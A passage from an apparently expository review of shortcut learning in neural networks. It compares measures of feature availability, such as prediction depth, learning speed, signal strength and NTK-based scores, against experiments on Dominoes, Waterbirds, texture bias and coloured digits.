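A nearest-neighbour vote depends on distances, so unlike K, it responds to signal strength. In the four-point example, K is the same for a and b at the input, because a linear regression predicts both perfectly. If each point has ten training examples, the 20 nearest neighbours of a new example at (2, 1) are the ten at (2, 1) and the ten at (2, −1), the closest other point. All 20 have the same value of a, but they split evenly on b and on ab. The vote therefore predicts a but not b, even though both features are linear.

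### Which spurious features become shortcuts?

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to separate harmful spurious features from benign ones. They call a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in training but not in the test data. They call a spurious feature harmful if breaking that correlation would make the label harder for the network to predict. They argue that a spurious feature is harmful when it is easier than the core feature.

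Their clearest test uses Dominoes, a dataset in which each input consists of two small images, one above the other. The lower image provides the core feature and the upper one the spurious feature. Both always match the label in training, so they are equally predictive. The team measured a ResNet-18's accuracy with the upper image blanked out, where chance is 50%, and compared it with the average prediction depths of the image sets.

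| Upper image (average depth) | Lower image (average depth) | Accuracy with the upper image blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 51% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 69% |

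In the first five pairs, the network relied on the image with the lower depth. In the last pair, the depths differed by only 1.1, and the accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs. Different random starting weights led the network to rely on different features. The gap of 1.7 between digits and clothing was enough for a consistent result.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between complexity and importance, because both features are equally predictive and the outcome comes from a separate test. But the six pairs reuse the same few image sets, so the six predictions are not independent. Blanking an image also does not put the features in conflict, so a network that could use either image but followed the upper one whenever the two disagreed would still pass the blanking test.

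On real data, Murali and colleagues used prediction depth to detect shortcuts early in training. They trained a 121-layer network to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest drain, visible in the image. After one epoch, many images had a prediction depth of only 4 or 40 layers, which is suspicious for a diagnosis that radiologists find difficult. Heat maps indicated that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained network scored 0.94 at separating sick from healthy patients when the sick patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, where 0.5 is chance.

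However, low depth is not a reliable sign of a shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares ResNet-18s trained on chest X-rays with and without an artificial shortcut. When the shortcut was noise spread over the whole image, classifiers attached to the earliest layers were already overconfident. When it was confined to a small area, only classifiers attached to later layers were overconfident, so a search for early peaks could miss it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* trained some blocks of a network on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data, to measure how much each block contributed to the loss of accuracy. In fine-tuned models, the dataset and the model accounted for 87% of the variation in where the network encoded the shortcut, so no fixed layer can separate shortcuts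 from other features.

### Learning speed

Experimenters can measure learning speed without choosing layers. They train a new network to predict each feature alone and count the steps until the network reaches a chosen accuracy. Steps are the same unit for every feature, so experimenters can compare a colour with a parity, for example.

In the four-point example, the logistic regression used earlier for description length learns *a* exactly four times as fast as *b*. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of *a* after a training time (step size times number of steps) of 2.5, and to the correct value of *b* after 10.2. It never learns *ab*. For networks that behave like fixed kernels, such learning speeds can be calculated from the kernel's eigenvalues without training.

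When two features both predict the label perfectly and the network learns one clearly faster, learning speed alone is a good guide to which one it will rely on. Once the network fits the training data with the faster feature, almost no error remains to drive the learning of the slower one. The pairs in Dominoes with a large difference in depth are consistent with this explanation, if depth is a rough guide to learning speed.

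An imperfect shortcut leaves some error. Suppose that a network has learned a shortcut with predictivity λ and gives the class that it indicates a probability of λ, which is the best it can do with the shortcut alone. Under the usual logistic loss, each example pushes the output towards the correct label with a force equal to the probability still assigned to the wrong one. This force is 1 − λ on the examples where the shortcut is right and λ on the others. For a core feature that is always right, the average push is

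λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

At the start of training, when both classes have a probability of one half, the push is 0.5. If the time needed to learn the core feature is inversely proportional to the push, the shortcut delays it as follows:

| Predictivity of the shortcut | Remaining push | Time needed for the core feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.04 times as long |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.8 times as long |
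| 0.99 | 0.02 | 25 times as long |
| 1 | 0 | never learned |

This simplified calculation leaves out how a network builds the core feature in its hidden layers, but experiments show a similar pattern. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) measures complexity by learning time and trains a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on data containing a shortcut and a core feature that always gives the correct label. In one experiment, the core feature was a parity of ten bits, and the shortcut was a parity of four bits that matched the label on 90% of examples. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The shortcut's predictivity made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the network eventually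 computed the core feature perfectly.

The network therefore need not end up relying on the faster feature if the slower one is better evidence and training continues for long enough. But Qiu and colleagues gave the network an unlimited supply of new examples. When they used a limited dataset, slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance. A network can memorise a small number of exceptions to the shortcut, which removes the error that would otherwise train it to use the core feature. Memorisation may be one reason why Hermann and Lampinen's network, with only 256 training strings, relied more on the linear feature than on the more predictive XOR feature.

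Learning speeds measured separately for each feature can also be misleading when learning one part of a feature helps with the next. Qiu and colleagues tested "staircase" functions, which combine x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, where each term builds on the one before. On these, the network learned the core feature and the shortcut at the same time rather than one after the other.

How much a network relies on a feature also depends on the order of its training data. Park and colleagues' networks relied less on a texture if it predicted the label poorly early in training. Degrading the images often did not prevent the shortcut if the texture still predicted the label. Measuring how quickly a network learns a feature with perfect labels does not capture this effect.

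### Scores from networks that have already learned

A score from a trained network may reflect the outcome of training rather than what caused that outcome. For example, Fel and colleagues' most important features became less complex during training. Lampinen and colleagues observed a related effect in the network that learned one easy and one hard feature. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

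Prediction depth also depends on the training method. Baldock and colleagues trained a network on the same photographs in two ways, first with standard training and then with a loss that does not reward confidence and very small steps, each computed on the whole dataset. The gap between the two highest class scores was about 80,000 times smaller in the second network, which grouped the training images by class only in its last layers. Its prediction depths were much higher than those of the first network.

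Scores from trained networks may still be usable despite these results. Availability concerns what training can extract, so a score that involves no training misses the effect of the optimizer. A score is circular only if it comes from the same network whose reliance it is meant to explain. Scimeca and colleagues avoided this by measuring each cue in separate reference networks. The depths of the separate image sets in Dominoes come close to this design, but the early peaks in the X-ray network do not, because that network had already been trained on the drains and the disease together.

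Murali and colleagues also ranked their image sets without using a deep network's layers. They trained a group of linear models on each set and measured how uncertain the predictions were. Uncertainty was lowest for characters with a white patch, followed by digits, clothing, plain characters and photographs, which is the same order as by prediction depth. This agreement suggests that the ranking does not depend only on how one deep network arranged its layers.

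Reference networks require labels for every feature, so they cannot rank a feature that nobody has identified. Fel and colleagues' method finds features without labels, but only those that the network has learned. If a shortcut prevented the network from learning a core feature, that feature would not be among the 10,000 the method found.

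## How much does the strength of the signal in the input matter?

Program length and the number of layers describe how hard a feature is to compute. But two features that are equally easy to compute can take up different amounts of the input. Hermann and colleagues treat this difference as a separate part of availability and built datasets in which they could set it exactly.

### Amplification leaves predictivity unchanged

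Each example in their synthetic data comes from the same procedure:

1. Choose a label y, which is +1 or −1.
2. Draw two numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature, from bell curves with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a standard deviation of 1. The predictivity of each is the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below its μ.
3. Turn each number into a vector of 100 entries, e = α·w·z. Here w is a random direction of length 1, fixed for the whole dataset, and α is the amplification.
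4. For a nested feature, pass e through η random layers with tanh activations.
5. Add the two vectors to get the input x.

Amplification multiplies the signal and its noise by the same factor. A shortcut with predictivity 0.85 has a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 1. Amplifying it by 64 raises the mean to 66 and the standard deviation to 64. The shortcut's sign is still correct on 85% of examples, because multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the sign. The optimal classifier divides its weight on the shortcut by 64 and makes the same decisions. Any change in a network's reliance on the shortcut must therefore come from how the network learns.

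Repeating a feature has the same effect only if every copy carries the same noise. If four copies had independent noise, a classifier could reduce the noise by averaging the copies, which would raise the predictivity from 0.85 to 0.98. Adding such copies therefore changes the feature's predictivity as well as its availability.

### How far strength can outweigh evidence

In their main experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer ReLU networks on 3,200 examples. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9, varied the shortcut's predictivity, and made the shortcut up to 64 times as strong as the core feature. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the stronger one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The pattern held when the correlation between the features within each class was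 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The paper plots the decisions of only one network, which had a shortcut bias of 0.53. If the network and the optimal classifier both give the shared answer wherever the features agree, this bias means that, where the features conflict, the network followed the shortcut more often than the optimal classifier did, by about 26 percentage points. That is a large departure from the optimum, but well short of ignoring the core feature.

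Signal strength had much less effect on linear networks. When the features were equally predictive but the shortcut was 32 times as strong, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger shortcut bias than a linear network of the same size. Adding layers to a ReLU network increased the bias further. A linear network can undo amplification exactly by shrinking one weight, and doing so lowers the squared-error loss that Hermann and colleagues used. Lim and colleagues note a related tension in their theory of linear networks, where a feature with larger class means is learned faster but contributes less to the decision boundary.

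This immunity depends on the training data containing conflicts between the features. In the four-point example, the inputs are (2a, b), so a is amplified by a factor of 2. If a linear model starts from zero weights and trains only on (2, 1) and (−2, −1), where a and b agree, its weights can move only along the direction (2, 1). Under squared error they end at (0.4, 0.2), which fits both points exactly and leaves no error to change the weights further. At the conflicting input (2, −1), the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model follows a.

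The choice of activation function matters in images too. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports an experiment on collages that combine a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR. A ReLU network relied only on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. Other activation functions could steer training towards different features, but they didn't eliminate shortcut learning.

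### Nesting makes a feature harder to recover

To test nesting, Hermann and colleagues gave both features an amplification of 0.1. They applied a steep tanh function to the shortcut once, and passed the core feature through a random network of varying depth. The trained networks were biased towards the shallow feature. The evidence is weaker than for amplification because each result averages three runs instead of ten.

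Two features amplified equally at the start can reach the trained network with different strengths, because tanh also changes the size of the signal. The function here was tanh(100x), so by the second layer nearly every entry was close to +1 or −1. The nested feature's signal was therefore at least as large as the shallow one's when it reached the trained network. The network still preferred the shallow feature, which is evidence against signal strength as the explanation.

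Nesting covers only some kinds of complexity, however. The random layers had no offsets, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing the sign of z reverses the sign of the whole embedded vector. XOR doesn't change sign this way, since the product ab has the same value at (2, 1) and (−2, −1). No number of these layers can therefore turn a latent feature into an XOR of its inputs, so a measure that ranks nested features correctly might still fail on parities.

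### From amplitude to area

Hermann and colleagues then drew the two features as objects in 224 by 224 pixel images. The shortcut was a circle, the core feature was a square, and each feature's value set its object's colour. They placed the objects at random without overlap. Starting from an area of 400 pixels, they made the circle up to five times as large as the square. When the two features were equally predictive, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 grew with the circle's size. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

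α denotes both the ratio of areas and the amplification of vectors, but the two are not on the same scale. An object with four times as many pixels, at the same contrast, adds a vector that is only twice as long. By this measure, an object that filled the entire image would have an amplification of about 11 relative to the 400-pixel square, far below the 64 in the vector experiments. However, a ResNet averages its last convolutional activations over the image, and a detector that responds everywhere on the object contributes to that average in proportion to the object's area. It isn't obvious whether amplification should scale with area or with its square root.

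The idea of measuring strength in pixels came from *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022). Wolff and Wolff drew ten features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) and trained ResNet-18s on five classes each, with every class defined by a pair of features, such as a plus sign with a blue circle. They then showed each network new pairings of features from different classes and counted how often it chose each feature's class.

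The networks' preference for a feature rose roughly in line with the number of pixels it covered. The strongest part of the experiment is that the preferences reversed when Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the large and small features. When they controlled for size, they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. This suggests that some apparent preferences for a type of feature are preferences for larger features.

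Three other changes made networks prefer a feature less, even when its size stayed the same: varying its hue between images, blending its hue towards that of another class, and leaving it out of some training images. Wolff and Wolff summarise the results as signal minus noise, and count all three changes as noise. The formula has no units or weights, so it can't predict how many extra pixels would compensate for a given variation in hue. It also combines availability with predictivity, since a feature that is missing from half the images of its class is worse evidence of that class.

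Covering a large area of the input is not enough to make a feature available to a network. In an experiment that Wolff and Wolff reproduced, each training image of a handwritten digit also contained a single pixel whose position identified the class. According to the original study, networks trained on these images scored only 13% on digits without the pixel, although the digit covers far more of the image. Wolff and Wolff then retrained on only the digits most typical of their class, and the networks classified digits fairly well once the training digits were sufficiently alike. The pixel stays in the same place for every image of a class, while handwriting varies, and this difference in consistency can outweigh a large difference in area.

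### Texture bias and the size of the texture

The claim that ImageNet classifiers prefer texture to shape rests largely on cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The software that made these images also spread the texture over the background, so texture took up much more of the image than shape did. Wolff and Wolff changed only the test images and kept the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The second column below gives shape decisions as a share of all decisions for either cue, and the third gives the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

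| Test images | Decisions by shape | Classified by shape or texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Background replaced by a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Background blank | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Background blank, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Background blank, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Shrinking the object favours shape because halving its width halves the length of the outline but quarters the textured area. The last row is less informative than the others because the network recognised neither cue in most of those images.

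Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background texture to white in six steps. They showed each model a reference image, a second image with the same shape, and a third with the same texture, and recorded which of the two produced activations closer to the reference's. A pretrained ResNet-50 matched by shape 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white one. The share of shape matches rose at every step in all the models, reaching 70 to 80% in two vision transformers and a model trained on video from a child's head camera.

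Size had a similar effect. With the objects at 20% of their original size and in the same position, all models matched by shape at least 90% of the time. But in a later test with unfamiliar shapes and textures, a ResNet-50 trained without labels by a method called DINO became more shape-biased as the objects grew, which Tartaglini and colleagues could not explain. An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape in many conditions, but its choices fell to chance when the unfamiliar objects no longer overlapped, so some of its shape matches were probably due to shared pixels.

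These two studies altered the images after training, so they show only that a trained network's choice between cues depends on how much of each cue is present. The experiment with circles and squares directly tests the stronger claim that networks learn to use whichever cue covers more of the training images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they removed one cue at a time instead of setting two in conflict. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the textures. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes. They argue that when two cues conflict, one can determine the network's answer because it is more salient, even if the network depends on the other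 in ordinary images.

Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how thoroughly each operation removed its target. The result still makes texture a doubtful example of a feature that networks rely on because it is more available, at least until someone compares the two cues at equal strength.

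### Weakening the background in Waterbirds

Hermann and colleagues changed the Waterbirds images in several ways. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background and took away the background's colour. They also added noise to the background, either independently at each pixel or in smooth patches like those of natural scenery, and removed its fine detail with a filter that kept only low spatial frequencies, meaning patterns that repeat few times across the image. The changes ranged from mild to extreme. In their illustrations the bird's size runs from 5% to 95%, and they removed up to eight of the image's nine cells, leaving only the middle one with the bird.

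Each kind of change was run at least 500 times. Like the other changes, noise and the loss of fine detail made ResNet-18s rely more on the bird. Heat maps were consistent with this, showing that a network trained with birds at 80% size responded mainly to the bird, and one trained with birds at 40% size responded mainly to the background.

The same manipulations affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whose hidden layers stayed frozen while a new output layer learned the task. Pretraining reduced the reliance on the background overall. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the network had already learned to ignore some of the changes. The experiment therefore tests how strongly the two features appear in existing activations, and the effects could differ if training also changed the hidden layers.

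Weakening a real background, unlike lowering its amplification, can also make it less predictive in practice. The experimenters still assigned water backgrounds to waterbirds at the same rate, so the nominal predictivity was constant. But heavy noise can make a lake unrecognisable, and removing all eight outer cells leaves hardly any landscape. An optimal classifier would also rely less on such a background. The mild versions are better evidence about availability, because a person or a good classifier could still tell water from land.

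A parallel experiment on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset used "attractive" as the core feature and "smiling" as the other. As smiling became more predictive, accuracy on faces where the two labels disagreed fell by more than an optimal classifier's would. But Hermann and colleagues did not vary the strength of the smile, so calling smiling more available only restates the result.

### What counts as strength in real data?

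Two cues can rank differently by area, contrast and share of variance. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and each cue adds its contrast to its pixels for one class and subtracts it for the other.

| | Wide, faint cue | Small, bright cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 1,600 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contrast summed over pixels | 160 | 50 |
| Variance summed over pixels | 16 | 25 |

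The wide cue is stronger if strength is measured by area or total contrast, but the small cue is stronger if it is measured by contrast per pixel or variance. A linear model that starts from zero weights learns faster from the small cue because it has more variance. A network that averages many local detectors might favour the wide cue.

Variance also depends on how often the cue changes between images. If 95% of images showed the same value of a cue, its variance would fall to 19% of the figure in the table, even though the cue would look the same. A sky that looks the same in every photograph contributes no variance, however large it is. A cue's position in the image also matters, at least for some pretrained models. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) investigates a bias towards the centre of the image in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions.

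Of these quantities, the share of variance has the most theory behind it. Li and colleagues prove that, for an approximate version of the kernel of a two-layer network, the leading directions stay close to the directions of greatest variance in the input if different images are not too similar. Features that dominate the variance should then be learned first. Their result also explains how noise with no information about the label can affect the choice of feature. In a simplified model, a feature has strength β and random noise of size σ disturbs the matrix of similarities between examples. With many examples, the squared overlap between the feature and the direction that survives is

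1 − σ²/β² if β > σ, and 0 otherwise

With noise of size 1, a shortcut of strength 4 has an overlap of 0.94 and a core feature of strength 1.25 has an overlap of 0.36. When the noise rises to 1.3, the shortcut's overlap falls only to 0.89, while the core feature's falls to zero. Li and colleagues observed the corresponding effect in coloured digits, where adding noise to the images increased the bias towards colour. The effect of noise depends on which feature it covers. In Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues added noise only to the background, which reduced the bias towards that shortcut.

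A strength score has to be computed on the images as the network receives them, because preprocessing can change all these quantities. Standard normalisation divides each colour channel by one constant, so two cues in the same channel keep their relative strength. If nothing else varied at those pixels, dividing each pixel by its own standard deviation would raise both contrasts in the table to 1 and change the summed variances to 1,600 and 100, reversing their order. Full whitening would make the two cues equally strong. Halving the resolution would keep a plain patch's contrast but could erase fine stripes. Hermann and colleagues' Waterbirds pipeline cut random squares 200 pixels wide from each image and enlarged them to 224, which increased the area of everything that remained by a quarter.

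### Strength in the theory of gradient starvation

The word "strength" has a different technical meaning in work by Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*. They study networks that are wide enough to behave like linear models of their gradients. For each training example, they take the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights, multiply it by the example's label, and stack the results in a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions:

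YΦ = U S Vᵀ

Φ contains the gradients and Y contains the labels. Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, the corresponding entry of S is its strength, and the corresponding column of U gives its weight in each example. Feature 1 "starves" feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens under cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, when two features differ in strength and occur together in examples to a small degree.

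Hermann and colleagues object that this strength confounds predictivity with availability. Predictivity affects the strength through the inputs. The definition also includes the labels, but shuffling them only multiplies some rows of the matrix by −1, which changes U and leaves the singular values, and therefore the strengths, the same. In a linear model, the gradient is the input itself, so the squared strength of a feature considered alone is the sum of its squared values over the training set. For the synthetic data above, that averages α²(1 + μ²) per example. If two features both have amplification α = 1, one with predictivity 0.9 has an average squared strength of 2.64 per example and one with predictivity 0.85 has 2.07, although neither is easier to extract.

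The problem is clearer when features are absent from some examples. Suppose one cue has a magnitude of 2 but appears in only a quarter of the examples, and another has a magnitude of 1 and appears in all of them. Each cue's sign gives the correct label whenever the cue appears. Both cues have an average squared value of 1, so they get the same strength score, even though the rare cue predicts the label correctly on only 62.5% of examples (guessing at random when it is missing) and the common one on 100%.

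Worse, if both cues are in the same dataset, the decomposition does not return them separately. They occur together in a quarter of the examples, so the perpendicular directions it finds are their sum and their difference, with squared strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 per example. Neither number measures the strength of a feature that the experimenter would have named.

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they showed that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. They altered the light intensity of photographs of cats and dogs so that it indicated the class. The trained network failed to learn whiskers and outlines, which were still present but far less frequent than the difference in light.

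The later paper's experiment on coloured digits has the same ambiguity. Colour matched the label on 80 or 90% of the training images, while the digit's shape could predict the label on only 75%, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. A standard network scored 23.7% when the link between colour and label was reversed. Colour was the better evidence in the training data, so a difference in availability isn't needed to explain this failure.

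## Can one kernel score combine complexity and strength?

In the four-point example, signal strength separates a from b but cannot rank ab. Complexity ranks ab last but cannot separate the other two. A score based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) can rank all three because it measures how quickly gradient training would fit a feature's values, regardless of what makes them easy or hard to fit.

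### From gradients to a kernel

Suppose a network takes one small training step on a single example x′. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at x′ and to the weight's effect on the output there. The step also changes the output at any other input x, by an amount proportional to

K(x, x′) = Σ_w (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w)

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all the weights w. This is the NTK. If K(x, x′) is large and positive, raising the output at x′ also raises it at x. If it is negative, the output at x falls.

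For a linear classifier, the gradient is the input itself, so K multiplies two inputs coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. With inputs (2a, b), the kernel values between (2, 1) and the inputs (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) are 5, 3, −3 and −5. If the outputs start at zero, the total push at (2, 1) is the sum of these four values, each multiplied by the label of its example:

- With a as the label, the push is 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16.
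- With b as the label, it is 5 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 4.
- With ab as the label, it is 5 − 3 + 3 − 5 = 0.

For a, every example pushes the output at (2, 1) in the right direction. For b, two examples push it in the wrong direction and partly cancel the other two, and for ab, the pushes cancel completely. The same happens at the other three inputs, so multiplying the matrix of kernel values by the list of labels for a, b or ab returns the same list scaled by 16, 4 or 0, respectively. Each list is an eigenvector of the matrix, and its scaling factor is the eigenvalue.

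Any labelling is a sum of eigenvectors. If the kernel stays constant and the loss is squared error, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ falls to e^(−λt) of its initial value after training time t. The error for a therefore falls to 10% of its initial value at t = 0.14, the error for b does so at t = 0.58, and the error for ab never falls. When a labelling has parts along several eigenvectors, the network fits the part with the largest eigenvalue first.

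In networks that are not very wide, the kernel changes during training, so the initial kernel describes the first steps better than the later ones.

### The score on the four-point example

Lim and colleagues define the availability of a feature g, written as a list of +1 and −1 labels, as

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖_F)

Here ‖g‖² is the number of examples, and the Frobenius norm ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The score is the average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by how much of g lies along its eigenvector, divided by ‖K‖_F to remove the kernel's overall scale. For the linear kernel, ‖K‖_F is √(16² + 4²) = 16.5, so a scores 16/16.5 = 0.97, b scores 0.24 and ab scores 0.

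| Kernel | a | b | ab | Same label everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, only the output weights train | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| ReLU, both layers train | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| ReLU, both layers train, hidden units have offsets | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The ReLU rows are for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The second row uses the ReLU kernel from Hermann and colleagues, which corresponds to training only the output weights. Its values at (2, 1) are 5, 3.39, 0.39 and 0. Opposite inputs such as (2, 1) and (−2, −1) never activate the same hidden unit, so they no longer counteract each other. The push for ab is 5 − 3.39 − 0.39 + 0 = 1.22, so ab's score is positive.

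When the hidden weights also train, ab overtakes b. Some hidden units are active only where b is +1, and others only where b is −1. The first group can pass on the strong signal 2a and the second group can pass on its negative, which together produce ab. So ab benefits from the strength of a, while b does not. Giving each hidden unit a random offset, drawn like its other weights, puts b ahead again.

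These small differences determine what such a network does when the features conflict. If it trains on (2, 1) and (2, −1), where b and ab agree, and behaves exactly like its kernel, its output at (−2, 1) is 0.24 when only the output weights train, −0.11 when both layers train, and 0.20 with offsets. The network therefore follows b in the first and third cases and ab in the second, each time the feature with the higher score. Even with a single hidden layer, whether the weak signal of b or the complexity of ab is the greater disadvantage depends on which layers train and whether the network has offsets.

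### An exchange rate between strength and complexity

For larger inputs, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give an approximate formula for the eigenvalues. They first find the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, with variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on. The eigenvectors are then approximately polynomials in the coordinates along these directions. For a polynomial that uses direction i to the power αᵢ, the eigenvalue is

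λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …

where ℓ is the total degree, α₁ + α₂ + …, and c_ℓ is a coefficient that depends on the network's kernel and the typical size of the inputs. The variances measure strength and the degree measures complexity, so one number contains both.

For example, suppose that c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.05, and the data have a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A linear feature of the weak direction has an eigenvalue of 1. A quadratic feature of the strong direction has an eigenvalue of 0.05 × 10² = 5, so the network would learn it five times as fast as the linear feature, despite its greater complexity. If both variances were 1, the network would learn the quadratic feature 20 times more slowly than a linear feature of either direction.

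Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases of the kernel, and propose it as a testable approximation in other cases. It closely matched the measured eigenvalues and eigenvectors for several kernels on real image datasets. They also trained fully connected networks whose hidden layers learn new features, and these learned polynomials of CIFAR images in the predicted order. This is evidence that the ranking can hold even when the kernel changes during training, although the networks learned given target functions and did not have to choose between competing cues. The formula covers kernels that are unaffected by rotating the input, which include those of fully connected networks but not convolutional ones.

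### Tests on shortcut labels

Lim and colleagues tested their score on Waterbirds and CelebA with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, computing the kernel from 500 random training images. On both datasets the shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels.

The test is weak as a forecast because Lim and colleagues derived the shortcut labels from the trained network's own predictions. They divided the test images into four groups by bird and background, and gave each group the label the network predicted for most of its images.

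| Group | Share that the network called waterbirds | Shortcut label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 92.7% | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 47.2% | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 24.0% | landbird |
| Landbird on land | 0.6% | landbird |

The resulting label is "waterbird on water", not "water". It differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land, and only because the network misclassified slightly more than half of those. If the network had classified three percentage points more of them as waterbirds, the procedure would have returned the true labels. The network's predictions agreed with the shortcut labels on about 83% of test images and with the true labels on about 82%.

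The two labellings also agree on about 99% of the training images, so they differ on six or seven of a typical 500. With cross-entropy, the shortcut label's score after 1,000 training updates was higher by 0.015 on average over five runs, with a spread of 0.045. With squared error, the gap was 0.018 and the spread 0.008.

Class imbalance could explain a gap of this size without any contribution from the background. About 78% of the training images show landbirds, and the shortcut label labels a further 1.3% as landbirds. Its squared overlap with the constant label "landbird everywhere" is therefore 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the true label. A constant label can have a high kernel score, as in the ReLU rows of the four-point example. If it has one here, the larger overlap raises the shortcut label's score by up to 0.03.

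The experiments on digits avoid these problems because the shortcut label depends only on the cue and the classes are roughly balanced. A two-layer ReLU network was trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a cue, either colour or a small patch in the corner, that matched the label on 95% of the training images. The shortcut label scored higher than the true label by 0.098 for colour and 0.016 for the patch, with spreads of 0.013 and 0.006. The test predictions were closer to the shortcut labels only early in training, and the network later learned much of the digits' shape. It reached about 92% accuracy with the colour cue, compared with over 98% on ordinary digits. The score was therefore better at identifying the feature the network learned first than the one it relied on at the end.

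Lim and colleagues also enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, and its score rose. This agrees with the pixel-footprint experiments, in which networks preferred larger features, although here Lim and colleagues measured the patch's score rather than the network's reliance on it.

A comparison on photographs of cats and dogs, in which most cats were dark and most dogs were bright, links the score more directly to behaviour. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the colour-based shortcut label scored higher than the true label early and late in training, and the network's predictions depended more on the shortcut. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the true label scored higher and the predictions followed it more closely. Both networks were trained on the same photographs, so the score reflected a difference between the networks that could not be measured from the images alone.

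### Why correlation raises the score

In the four-point example, a shortcut's score can rise with its predictivity even when the kernel function is fixed. If the two linear features agree on 95% of the examples instead of half, the score for b with the linear kernel rises from 0.24 to 0.88, although the signal for b is as weak as before.

The higher score correctly predicts how fast the network would fit b as a label, since the network could get 95% of the examples right by using a. But the score is weak evidence of how easily the network can extract b itself. Experimenters could avoid this problem by computing the kernel on images in which the features vary independently, like those Hermann and Lampinen used for their probes. That would require enough images of every combination of features, which real datasets may not contain.

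### When a stronger shortcut hides another

The same dependence on other features helps explain why the score missed the background shortcut in the Waterbirds images with smaller birds. The label "landbird everywhere", which the network learned first, had a high score, and this raised the scores of labels that classify more images as landbirds. The background label classifies fewer images as landbirds than the true label does, because more landbirds stand in front of water than waterbirds in front of land.

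Lim and colleagues suspect that predictivity decided the outcome later in training. The background matches the true label on 95% of the training images, while "landbird everywhere" matches it on only 78%. After the network had fitted the constant label, much of the error remained, and the background could reduce it further. A single average over eigenvectors cannot represent this order of learning. An experimenter could subtract the constant part of every label before computing the score, but this would only address a competing shortcut they already know about.

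### Does a stronger feature end up with less influence?

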